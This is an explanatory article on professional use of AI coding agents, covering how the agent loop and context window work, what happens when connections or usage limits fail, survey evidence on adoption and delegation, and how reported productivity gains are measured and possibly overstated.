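# AI coding agents in professional programming: reported gains, dependence and working offline

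## What a coding agent is and why it needs a connection

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands, repeating these steps until a programming task is done. The programmer describes the task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in ordinary language. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples. The software usually runs on the programmer's laptop while the model runs on the supplier's servers. The two exchange messages over the internet many times during a task, so the agent can't continue if the connection drops.

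Programmers write a program as text in a programming language, save it in files and run it to see whether it does what they intended. A large project has thousands of files, and much of the job is finding the few lines that matter. A command is a line of text that makes the computer do something, such as list the files in a folder or start a program. A test is a small program that runs one part of the main program and compares the result with the right answer. Programmers run tests after a change to find out whether they have broken anything.

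### Completion, chat and agents

A code completion tool suggests the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts them with a keypress. With chat, the programmer asks a question in a separate window, copies the code from the reply into the right file, runs it and pastes any error message back into the chat. An agent does the copying, running and pasting for the programmer. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its glossary, where chat assistants "only respond with text you must apply yourself".

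The tools moved from the first of these to the last in about four years. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, previewed its completion tool Copilot in June 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 the software engineer Goedecke tried to build an agent on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Models then had no built-in way to request an action, so Goedecke had to tell the model to write requests in a fixed format, then extract them from its text. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) says agents became mainstream with the arrival of Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April. By September, *Designing agentic loops*, by the programmer Willison (2025), was describing agents that ran the code they had written and corrected its errors. Ververs and colleagues date a further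 jump in reliability to November 2025, when Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.5. Better models explain much of the change, though Goedecke also credits the software around them.

### The loop

That surrounding software is the harness. It sends the model its context and carries out its actions. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines agents as things that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and the harness supplies both the tools and the loop.

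*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how the cycle runs in Codex. The harness first assembles the prompt, a long text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any notes the programmer has written about the project, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the programmer's request. It sends this text, rather than the whole project, to the server, where the model produces a response.

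The response is either a tool call or an ordinary message to the programmer. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as open a file or run a test. The harness does it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The contents of files reach the server this way, a few files at a time, as the model requests them. If the response is a message with no tool call, the loop ends. The message may report finished work or contain a question for the programmer.

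The number of times an agent repeats the loop varies widely. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to publish their logs. By September 2026 the collection held more than 229,000 prompts and 1,996,558 tool calls, or nearly nine calls per prompt. Over 45% of the calls were commands, many of them for handling files. Agents tended to read and search first, and to edit and run tests later. These programmers are early adopters, and many of their prompts only ask for an explanation of existing code, so the average is a poor guide to how long a repair takes.

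### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes six tokens with its trailing space. Each token is a number in the model's vocabulary. Suppliers bill by the token, but they also sell subscriptions with a usage limit, which caps how much a user may use the model in a given period. An employer can also set such a cap.

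A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the entire conversation each time, including every file and test result so far. Suppose a task's first request is 15,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000. The fifteenth request is then 43,000 tokens, and the fifteen together total 435,000. Doubling the number of calls to thirty roughly triples the total, to 1,320,000. In general, *n* calls that start at *P* tokens and grow by *d* each time send *nP* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

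Those 435,000 tokens would cost $4.35 at the $10 per million input tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The real bill would be lower, because suppliers store the computation for text they have just processed and charge less for reusing it. Bolin explains that with this caching, the computing work grows roughly in line with the length of the conversation. The saving depends on an exact match with the earlier text, so harnesses add to the end of a conversation and avoid editing the start.

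Each model's context window limits how long the conversation can grow. The window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 500 pages, according to Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?*, and Fable 5.1 has a window of a million tokens. When a conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces it with a summary and carries on. The summary can omit detailed instructions from early in the session.

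### A small bug fix, call by call

In a hypothetical example, borrowers complain that a library's program charges them a day's fine for books they return on the due date. The programmer asks the agent to fix this and add a test.

| Call | The model outputs (supplier's servers) | The harness acts (laptop) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to list the project's files | Returns the file names |
| 2 | A search for the word "fine" | Finds it in three files |
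| 3 | A request to open `fines.py` | Returns the text |
| 4 | A request to open `test_fines.py` | Returns the existing tests |
| 5 | A command to run all the tests | Runs them; all pass, so none covers this fault |
| 6 | A new test: a book returned on its due date costs nothing | Saves the test |
| 7 | A command to run the tests | Runs them; the new one fails, which confirms the fault |
| 8 | An edit to `fines.py`, so that a book becomes late the day after its due date | Saves the edit |
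| 9 | A command to run the tests | The new test passes, but one for reminder emails now fails |
| 10 | A request to open `reminders.py` | Returns the text, which turns out to rely on the old rule |
| 11 | An edit that gives the reminders their own date check | Saves the edit |
| 12 | A command to run the tests | Runs them; all pass |
| 13 | A search for other code that uses the rule | Finds none |
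| 14 | A request for a list of all changed lines | Returns the changes in three files |
| 15 | A message explaining the fix, with no tool call | Shows the message and stops |

Nobody set this order in advance. The agent makes the tenth call only because a test failed after the ninth. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar, shorter sequence for a request to fix failing tests, starting with a test run and ending with another to check the repair.

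Fifteen calls is a small job, and longer runs give the connection more chances to fail. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median run on SWE-bench, a set of real faults from open-source projects, took about 40 turns with a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and 70 to 74 with a much larger one. *TurnCost* (2026), which draws on a public collection of agent runs, gives typical lengths of 60 to 134 turns, depending on the model and harness.

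### What runs where

Everything in the right-hand column of the table happens on the laptop. The files stay there, and the tests run as fast as the laptop allows. But the laptop cannot produce the next tool call on its own. Anthropic describes Claude Code as a program that runs locally but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network.

Some items in the right-hand column can also depend on the network. In Claude Code's "auto" permission mode, now the default in terminal sessions, a second model reviews most actions before the harness carries them out. If the harness cannot reach that model, it does not approve the action automatically. Suppliers also offer cloud sessions, in which the harness runs on a remote machine too, with a copy of the project. A cloud session continues if the programmer closes the laptop or loses the connection, but the programmer cannot follow the work until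 they reconnect.

Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are hosted models, which run on a supplier's servers and which users reach over the internet. A local model runs on the programmer's own machine, where its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are stored. Users cannot download Claude's weights, so an agent built on Claude needs a connection however powerful the laptop is. Some harnesses can also use local models. Codex has a setting for the address it sends requests to, and Raschka's *Using Local Coding Agents* covers running both Codex and Claude Code with a model on the user's own hardware. The models that fit on such hardware are smaller. GLM 5.2, which Raschka called the strongest model with published weights at the time, was too large for consumer machines.

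### When the connection drops at the eighth call

If the laptop in the library example loses its connection as the harness makes the eighth call, the work from the first seven rounds is still on the disk. The project contains a new test that fails, and `fines.py` still has the fault. Claude Code has also saved each message and result to a file on the laptop.

If none of the response had arrived when the connection dropped, Claude Code retries up to ten times, with growing pauses, and then shows an error. The project stays as it was after the seventh call. If the model had already completed its tool call, the harness carries it out. It does not repeat the request because, according to Anthropic's guide to error messages, that could run the same tool calls twice. If the connection dropped in the middle of the tool call, the harness discards the fragment, so a dropped connection should not leave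 half an edit in a file.

An interruption can leave a repair half finished, though. If the eighth edit had gone through and the ninth call had failed, the fines would be right but the reminder emails would be wrong, and no test would yet have shown the error. A programmer taking over then would do well to run the tests first. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the programmer can undo the edits, but the copies do not cover changes to a database or any other remote system.

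Once the connection returns, the programmer can type "continue". The harness resends the whole conversation from its record on the laptop, and the model resumes from the last completed step. This resending makes long tasks expensive, but it makes recovery simple because nothing essential was on the server. These details describe Claude Code, and other harnesses may handle a lost connection less well.

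### Supplier down, user offline, over the limit, access withdrawn

An agent can also stop while the programmer's connection is working, because the supplier's servers have failed or have more requests than they can handle. Anthropic uses error code 500 for an internal failure and 529 for overload. It tracks capacity separately for each model, so switching to another Claude model sometimes helps during an overload. Otherwise the programmer can do little except wait or switch to another supplier, whose models may be running normally.

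A user who is offline cannot switch to another supplier, because every hosted model is out of reach. This can happen on a flight without wifi, or behind a company firewall that blocks model suppliers but not the rest of the internet. A local model can still do the tasks it is capable of.

When a user exceeds a usage limit, the supplier refuses further requests until a stated time or until someone pays for more, even though the connection and the service are both working. Claude subscriptions have a session limit and a weekly limit, both shared across models, and one burst of heavy use can reach the weekly limit before the session limit. In a company, an administrator may have to raise the cap. Error code 429 (too many requests) doesn't reliably show that a user has reached a limit, because Anthropic's servers sometimes also send it during a brief slowdown unrelated to the user's allowance.

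Access is withdrawn when the supplier or employer no longer permits the use at all. The supplier may suspend an account or retire a model, and an administrator may switch off a company's access. There is no reset time, and signing in again does not restore a suspended account. An expired login can look similar on screen, but signing in again fixes it.

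## Who uses coding agents and how they work with them

Most professional programmers now use a coding agent at work at least once a week. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) puts the share at 90%, based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. Other surveys from the same year, which reached different people and counted different things, give quite different figures.

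### Five meanings of adoption

The number of programmers a survey counts as adopters of coding agents depends on how the question is worded. Among five programmers at one firm, for example, the first might have a licence for an agent but never have opened it, the second might have tried it once, and the third might use it every day to explain old code but still type every line by hand. The fourth might have the agent write most of the lines but decide each step, and the fifth might hand over whole tasks and look only at the results. A survey could count all five as adopters or only the fifth.

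In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva studied engineers at Microsoft, their own employer, so they knew how many could have used an agent but didn't. A survey of use does not show this. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports the share of code written by agents, based on survey respondents' own estimates of their previous month's work. Delegation is the hardest to measure because tasks differ so much in size. Ververs and colleagues came closest by asking 171 agent users who should do each of 19 activities, with answers ranging from the programmer alone to the agent alone.

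| Meaning | Newest figure | Who it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having access | Everyone, by the study's design | Microsoft software engineers, January to April 2026 | Murphy-Hill and colleagues |
| Having tried an agent | 88% | 241 respondents, mostly in Germany, August and September 2026 | Ververs and colleagues |
| Using one daily | 68% | Over 15,000 professional developers worldwide, May to July 2026 | JetBrains |
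| Share of code written by agents | About 47% on average | The same developers | JetBrains |
| Share of work delegated | Answers favoured the agent for 4 of 19 activities | 171 agent users, August and September 2026 | Ververs and colleagues |

The 88% figure calls for caution because Ververs and colleagues recruited through their own networks and through LinkedIn groups about AI and software engineering, so they probably reached people with a strong interest in the subject. Of the same 241 people, about 54% used an agent daily or more often, and 11% had only tried one once or twice.

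### The Stack Overflow survey

Stack Overflow, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). It opened the survey on 23 June with the announcement *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026), kept it open for seven weeks, and published the results in October. Fewer than half of the respondents answered the questions about trust and attitudes, and several other percentages cover only respondents who already use AI.

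Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. This figure excludes people who use neither, so it is not comparable with the 68% from JetBrains, which is a share of all professional developers. 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Among people who use any AI tool daily, about a third spent four hours or more a day on it.

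Of the AI users, 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots, so at least 29% use both. Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) are the leading agents, presumably as shares of agent users. Those who develop with AI most often use it to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live versions that customers depend on.

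The answers about trust fit this pattern. Of the 14,304 people who answered, 48% trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Another 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks. About 12% do not trust it for most work, and fewer than 7% trust it for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow adds up every kind of trust to get 87%, but that total combines people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks with people who trust it for important decisions.

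The respondents are not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. This could underrepresent heavy users of AI, since 64% of respondents said they now visit the site less for simple questions. Comparisons with earlier years are also shaky, because the 2026 survey changed its question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were professional developers.

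### The JetBrains survey

JetBrains makes programming tools, including its own coding agents. It set quotas by region for its survey and weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its products. Its percentages for individual tools are shares of all professional developers, which makes them lower than Stack Overflow's. Claude Code was at 39%, GitHub Copilot at 21%, Codex at 16% and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, at 12%. In January, Claude Code was at 18% and Codex at 3%, but those figures come from a separate JetBrains (2026) survey of over 10,000 professionals.

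The difference in base explains only part of the gap between the two surveys. It would change every tool's share by about the same factor, but Claude Code's share is 1.7 times as high in the Stack Overflow results and Copilot's is 2.8 times as high. The surveys must also have reached different kinds of programmers or used different questions about Copilot. Claude Code's lead is probably real, since it appears in both, but its size is uncertain.

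JetBrains asked respondents what percentage of their code for work in the previous month was fully generated by agents, written with some AI help, or written without any. Respondents guessed from memory, and their answers averaged about 47%, 38% and 27%. These add up to 112% because respondents chose from ranges such as 21–40%, and the analysts used the middle of each range.

Agents wrote 47% of respondents' code on average, but the share varied widely. The analysts sorted respondents into three groups. About 31% of developers had agents write 84% of their code on average. Another 47% of developers mixed agents, assistance and some typing, and agents wrote 40% of their code. The remaining 23% still wrote most of their code by hand, with about 10% coming from agents. About a quarter of senior developers had agents generate more than 80% of their code, a larger share than among juniors. In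 China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers exceeded 80%, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK.

Web developers report an even higher share of AI-generated code. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, a post about an open survey, gives an average of 56%, up from 28% in 2025. According to the post, developers who already use AI are more likely to fill in a survey about AI. The share is plausibly above average in web programming anyway. JetBrains found that agents wrote 54% to 55% of the code of people who mainly use JavaScript, TypeScript or Go, while C and C++ programmers still wrote 38% of theirs by hand.

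Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey from April, found much less daily use. Of its 1,100 respondents, who were developers and other working professionals, 59% used agents at work and 37% used them daily, up from 31% and 14% in the company's 2025 survey. The April respondents included executives, researchers and students, but even among full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the server side of a program, only 40% used agents daily. The share who used no AI at all rose from 14% in 2025 to 21%. Programmers probably weren't giving up AI while the use of agents roughly doubled, so the 2025 and 2026 samples probably differed. In mid-2026, probably between two-fifths and two-thirds of programmers used agents daily, and some of the gap may be due to growth between April and July.

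### Traces on GitHub

Researchers can also look for signs of agent use in the code that programmers publish on GitHub. Agents often leave traces in repositories, which hold a project's files and their history; in commits, which are saved sets of changes; and in pull requests, which ask a project's maintainers to review changes and merge them. For example, a repository may contain a file of standing instructions for the agent, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, or a commit may list the agent as a co-author.

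Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 projects for traces of coding agents. They estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted agents by 21 February 2026. Younger projects were more likely to show traces, but large and mature projects adopted agents at rates similar to small ones. Commits made with an agent's help were larger than those made by people alone, and many added features or fixed bugs.

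These traces miss much of the use of agents. Users can switch off the co-author line in Claude Code and change the prefix that Codex gives to its branches, the parallel versions of a project. An agent that only explains code or finds the cause of a fault may leave no trace. Murphy-Hill and colleagues object that a "non-adopter" in such a study is only someone without a visible signal. The traces can also overstate use, since an instruction file can stay in a project long after its author has stopped using the agent. Unlike the surveys, these studies count projects, and a project with fifty contributors counts as an adopter if one of them uses an agent. Finding agents in a quarter of projects therefore does not mean that a quarter of programmers use them.

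A project that uses agents may use them only rarely. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida (2026) examined 25,264 pull requests by agents in 2,361 popular repositories from May to July 2025. The median repository had only one or two in the three months. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors took part in any of them. The 42% figure overstates contributors' reluctance, because the contributor count includes everyone who ever made a commit, including many people in old projects who left years ago. Both figures are also from before models improved in late 2025.

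### Who took up the tools at Microsoft

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers Copilot CLI, GitHub's agent for the command line (a window for typing commands), and could see both who had access and who used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed software engineers there from 5 January to 29 April. All of these engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, including an agent mode, so the study is about moving to a new kind of agent, not starting to use AI. The researchers excluded engineers who had Claude Code licences or had opened Copilot CLI before January, which removed some of the keenest users.

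An engineer counted as having tried the tool after opening it once, and as having stayed after using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days. "Staying" therefore refers to frequent use in the first two weeks, not long-term use. The retention model also held with thresholds of 3 and 7 days. The paper reports changes in odds, not the percentage of engineers who took up the tool. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an engineer had a 5% chance of trying Copilot CLI in a given week, a 216% increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 14%.

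| Characteristic of the engineer | Odds of trying | Odds of staying |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same second-level manager used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| Used Copilot in the editor on 60 or more days in the previous 13 weeks | +83% | 12% to 15% lower for all earlier Copilot users |
| Created two or more pull requests a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |

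Each row compares the engineer with someone without the characteristic, such as an engineer with no recent users among their colleagues. Engineers had 54% higher odds of trying the tool when a quarter or more of the colleagues with whom they regularly exchanged code reviews used it.

Engineers who had already used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try a coding agent but less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to. Rank and length of service made little difference. Engineers in the two most junior grades had 13% and 14% lower odds of trying an agent than mid-level engineers, and people in their first year at the company had slightly higher odds than those with 5 to 15 years.

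The strong association with colleagues' use has at least two possible explanations. Engineers may copy people they see working well with the tool, or people with similar work and tastes may end up in the same teams. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they work for a company that sells Copilot. Separately, they estimate that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have.

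Shortly after the study period ended, Microsoft announced that it would discontinue Claude Code licences for most of its engineers and told them to switch to Copilot CLI.

### Pressure from employers

High use could also mean that employers want it. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 programmers at work, all of whom had adopted AI tools because their workplaces required it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that employees at Microsoft may have taken a manager's use as a hint or an instruction. A manager's use was much more strongly associated with trying the tool than with continuing to use it. This fits with some people opening it mainly so that others would see they had tried it, but curiosity about what the manager was using would produce the same pattern.

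Some workplaces have also turned agent use into a contest. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report in *Fortune* about a dashboard where Meta employees could compete over how many tokens they used. Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user averaged 281 billion. Such a ranking rewards token use, but an agent can use many tokens without making progress. Colleagues can also create pressure to use agents. One respondent to the survey by Ververs and colleagues wanted to do some work alone "without being judged for working slower than with an agent".

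Pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Agents are common in GitHub projects, many of which have no employer behind them. Stack Overflow also reports that 62% of those who answered its question about attitudes to AI view it favourably, rising to 71% among daily users. The other 29% of daily users are neutral, negative or unsure. Some of them may use AI because it helps even though they dislike it, and others because someone expects them to. Figures for frequency of use cannot separate these groups, so high use is weak evidence that agents are useful. Asking people whether their employer requires or tracks their use would help to separate them.

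### Planning and splitting up tasks

In "vibe coding", a programmer describes the program they want and trusts the result without carefully reading the code. Huang and colleagues studied whether experienced professionals work this way. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 programmers, each with at least three years of professional experience, use agents on tasks the programmers chose themselves. Each programmer thought aloud during a 45-minute observation and was interviewed afterwards. The researchers also surveyed 99 experienced developers found through AI-related projects on GitHub. Only 6% of the people they emailed replied, so the respondents were likely to be enthusiasts, as the paper acknowledges.

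Eleven of the 13 programmers controlled the design of new features themselves, and the other two were only debugging. Most of the eleven wrote their own plan, and others revised one the agent had drafted. Two programmers worked from plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median participant averaged fewer than two steps per prompt.

One of them was adding a feature that let users score notes on a document from 1 to 4 by pressing a number key. In the prompt, the programmer described what the user should see, named the relevant parts of the code, and divided the job into three steps: add a score to the data, make the program respond to the keys, and display the result. The programmer then told the agent to do only the first step. Working this way takes more effort at the start, but the programmer can catch a misunderstanding in the first step before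 the agent builds the other two on it.

Survey respondents preferred to give agents work they could describe exactly. Huang and colleagues counted how many respondents mentioned each type of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents. The counts were 33 to 1 for simple tasks, 26 to 0 for repetitive ones and 19 to 2 for writing tests. Fewer respondents mentioned complex tasks as suitable than as unsuitable (3 to 16), and the same was true of older or existing code (3 to 17) and of business logic and other work that needs knowledge of the field (2 to 15). Respondents brought up these tasks themselves, so the counts show what came to mind, not how all 99 would have judged each task. Their answers reflect the models of autumn 2025.

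### Reviewing the result

The observed programmers reviewed the agent's code most closely when they knew the subject. Nine of the 13 were working in their own area and carefully checked every change. When something was wrong, five of the nine asked the agent to fix it, which kept the whole history in one conversation. The other four fixed the code by hand, in one case to avoid having to explain everything again later.

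Three programmers doing unfamiliar work let the agent lead the implementation and did not necessarily read the code. They watched its decisions, tested the program and sometimes stopped the agent from installing extra software. Huang and colleagues count this as control too. It is more careful than accepting the result unchecked but weaker than reading the code, because a program can behave correctly in every case the programmer tries and still contain a fault. The thirteenth programmer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

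In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run fully on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. But reading everything takes time, and some people find it dull. One respondent to Ververs and colleagues, who sees programming as a craft, said that judging code written by someone else soon becomes repetitive, until "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". That is one person's experience, but it suggests that a formal requirement to review code may be poor evidence of how carefully people do it.

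### Running agents in parallel

An agent may work for several minutes without needing input from the developer. A senior developer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that coding assignments often took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts and then several more to report errors, and that each round took 10 to 15 minutes. The developer could still use that time, saying "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task", such as a meeting or a colleague's code.

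Others use the time to start a second agent. Two agents editing the same files can overwrite each other's work, so programmers may give each one a separate copy of the project and merge the changes. One respondent to Ververs and colleagues described delegating fully when the requirements were clear, often in several projects at once, and said this had changed the job from implementing features to keeping a broader understanding of many projects. When a system was unfamiliar, the respondent first explored the code with the agent.

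In 2025, 31 of the 99 survey respondents in the study by Huang and colleagues mentioned using several agents. In the Stack Overflow survey of April 2026, 69% of agent users still worked with a single agent, while 17% used several specialised ones and 16% used several that overlapped or coordinated. Of those with several specialised agents, 85% used them daily, compared with 54% of those with one. Having more agents may lead people to use them more often, but people who already rely on agents are also more likely to set up several.

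### What has changed since 2025

Ververs and colleagues tried to measure the change directly. They studied writings and one recorded coding session by four experienced programmers who had adopted agents early: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. From this material they predicted whether the human, the agent or both would do each of 15 activities, then compared the predictions with the answers their 171 agent users gave in August and September 2026. The scale ran from 1 (human alone) to 5 (agent alone), and they treated averages between 2.5 and 3.5 as shared work.

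Two activities had moved from the human side to shared work: splitting a job into pieces small enough for a person to review, and judging which information matters for a task. In 2026, 43% of users gave the splitting mainly or entirely to the agent and 27% to the human, unlike the programmers of 2025 who handed out one or two steps at a time. Judging which information matters changed less, with 46% still assigning it to the human and 28% to the agent. The study attributes the shifts to better planning by agents and better automatic selection of what the model sees.

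Most agent users still leave final decisions to humans. Of these users, 86% left the decision about whether a change is ready to ship mainly or entirely to the human, and 83% did the same for deciding what a task must achieve. By contrast, 84% gave throwaway prototypes to the agent, and 66% gave it the job of writing code and checking it with tests. Users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must take responsibility for an agent's mistakes.

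The comparison sets four prominent programmers against a much broader group, so some of the difference may come from who was asked. The survey also asked who *should* do each activity, and what respondents actually do may differ. Still, the shift towards shared work is consistent with the JetBrains finding that agents now write nearly half of all code. Programmers seem to have handed over much of the typing and some of the planning, but they still decide whether to accept the result.

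How much users want to delegate depends on the task. Ververs and colleagues asked users to choose between cleanly dividing the work with the agent and collaborating closely with it. About a third preferred to collaborate on a familiar change that is easy to check, compared with 78% for an unfamiliar part of a system where mistakes would be hard to see. The preference also depends on what people enjoy. One respondent with almost 30 years of experience wrote, "I never want to write a single line again." Another, who sees programming as a craft, asked, "What is my value by only defining some tasks".

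## What developers say they gain

Programmers usually estimate what they gain from a coding agent by guessing how long a task they finished with it would have taken by hand. Some researchers have a language model make this guess from a record of the work. In both cases, nobody repeats the task without the agent, so the accuracy of the reported gain depends on the guess.

### Hours saved, speed and value

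Reports of gains use three measures that are easy to confuse. Hours saved is the time a task would have taken by hand minus the time it took with AI. Speed is the ratio of those two times, so a six-hour task finished in two hours went three times as fast. Value is how much the finished work is worth compared with what the same person would have finished without AI. Speed can rise much more than value because the agent may change which tasks the programmer does.

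Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week, and an agent cuts the usual week's work to 30 hours. The programmer uses the agent to build a dashboard of charts in the other ten hours. The dashboard would have taken 50 hours to build by hand. The team likes it, but it is worth only as much as five hours of ordinary work.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved on the usual work | 40 − 30 | 10 |
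| Hours saved on everything finished | (40 + 50) − 40 | 50 |
| Speed on the usual work | 40 ÷ 30 | 1.33 times |
| Speed on everything finished | (40 + 50) ÷ 40 | 2.25 times |
| Value | (40 + 5) ÷ 40 | 1.125 times |

The programmer could honestly give any of these figures in a survey. By one count, the agent saved 50 hours in a 40-hour week, and the dashboard includes all 50 in its speed calculation. But the employer got only 12.5% more value for the same salary, which the dashboard counts as five hours.

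### Task substitution

Building the dashboard is an example of task substitution, or taking on different tasks because AI reduces the effort they take. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, treats it like a problem economists have in measuring the cost of living. When one product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and the apparent saving depends on whether the economist prices the old shopping basket or the new one. For programmers, the old basket is the mix of tasks they would do without AI, and the new one is the mix they choose with it.

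METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the value gain lies between the speedup on the old tasks and the speedup on the new ones. It is at least as large as the speedup on the old tasks because the programmer could have kept doing the same mix faster. It is no larger than the speedup on the new tasks because nobody would have chosen the new mix if they had to do it by hand.

The size of the gain can vary widely depending on how it is measured. In one of METR's examples, an engineer writes documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one. METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root as the value of the work, so the engineer needs some of each. In an eight-hour day, the engineer gets the most value by producing four documents and 0.8 of a pull request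 without AI, or four of each with it. Doing the first day's work with AI would take 4.8 hours, a 67% gain in speed. Doing the second day's work by hand would take 24 hours, a 200% gain. The value of a day's work rises by 124%.

The dashboard example breaks this rule because the gain in value (12.5%) is smaller than the gain in speed on the usual work (33%). The rule assumes that people spend their time where it is worth most. With the agent, ten more hours of the usual work would have been worth 13.3 hours of work by hand, compared with five for the dashboard. Perhaps the programmer had no more of the usual work to do, or found the dashboard more fun. METR accepts that the order can reverse in practice, for instance when people misjudge how much AI helps with a task.

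METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has reduced the effort it takes, and that adds much less value than one would expect from its hours. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give the mathematics behind the idea in *Formal Uplift*. There is also some direct evidence that developers substitute one kind of task for another. Some developers in one of METR's trials said that once they had agents, they attempted different types of tasks, choosing ones that suited AI (METR, 2026).

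### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about value and speed. Academics and PhD students were the largest group (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). METR found most respondents through GitHub, academic directories, its own staff, their professional contacts and the social network X. About half regularly used Claude Code. On average they had programmed for 12 years and used agents for seven months.

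Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. The low response rate makes a selection effect likely, which is a bias that arises when the people or tasks missing from a study differ from those in it. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about AI more than most, or have unusual views on it.

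Respondents answered one question about speed and three about value. For the value questions, they first estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. They then estimated how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI.

The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question, and 3 times for speed. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher than the one for value because of task substitution, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Its example is an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the academic's overall speed is 0.9 + 3, or 3.9 times what it would be without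 AI.

METR also asked about value in two ways designed to produce matching answers, but the results differed noticeably. Someone who, without AI, would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that half its value would remain. Many respondents probably had no settled figure in mind.

METR also asked one of the value questions about the year before and the year ahead. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The same people gave all three answers in one survey, recalling the 2025 figure and predicting the 2027 one, so the rise is not a measured trend. The 2025 figure is especially doubtful because developers in METR's trial from that period overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points.

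METR looked for other signs that respondents were exaggerating. Its own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group it examined. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected or had work that suits AI less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also reviewed the seven people who had reported a gain of at least 10 times on two or more value questions. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. Two others described agent abilities that didn't match METR's own experience. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

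The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain because a language model estimated the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and an employee's willingness to pay is a poor measure of a benefit that goes mostly to the employer.

### Atlassian's fall from 68% to 26%

METR's respondents thought their gains had grown, but reported gains seemed to shrink in a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking programming work. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss article on the same survey, gives 25% for 2026.

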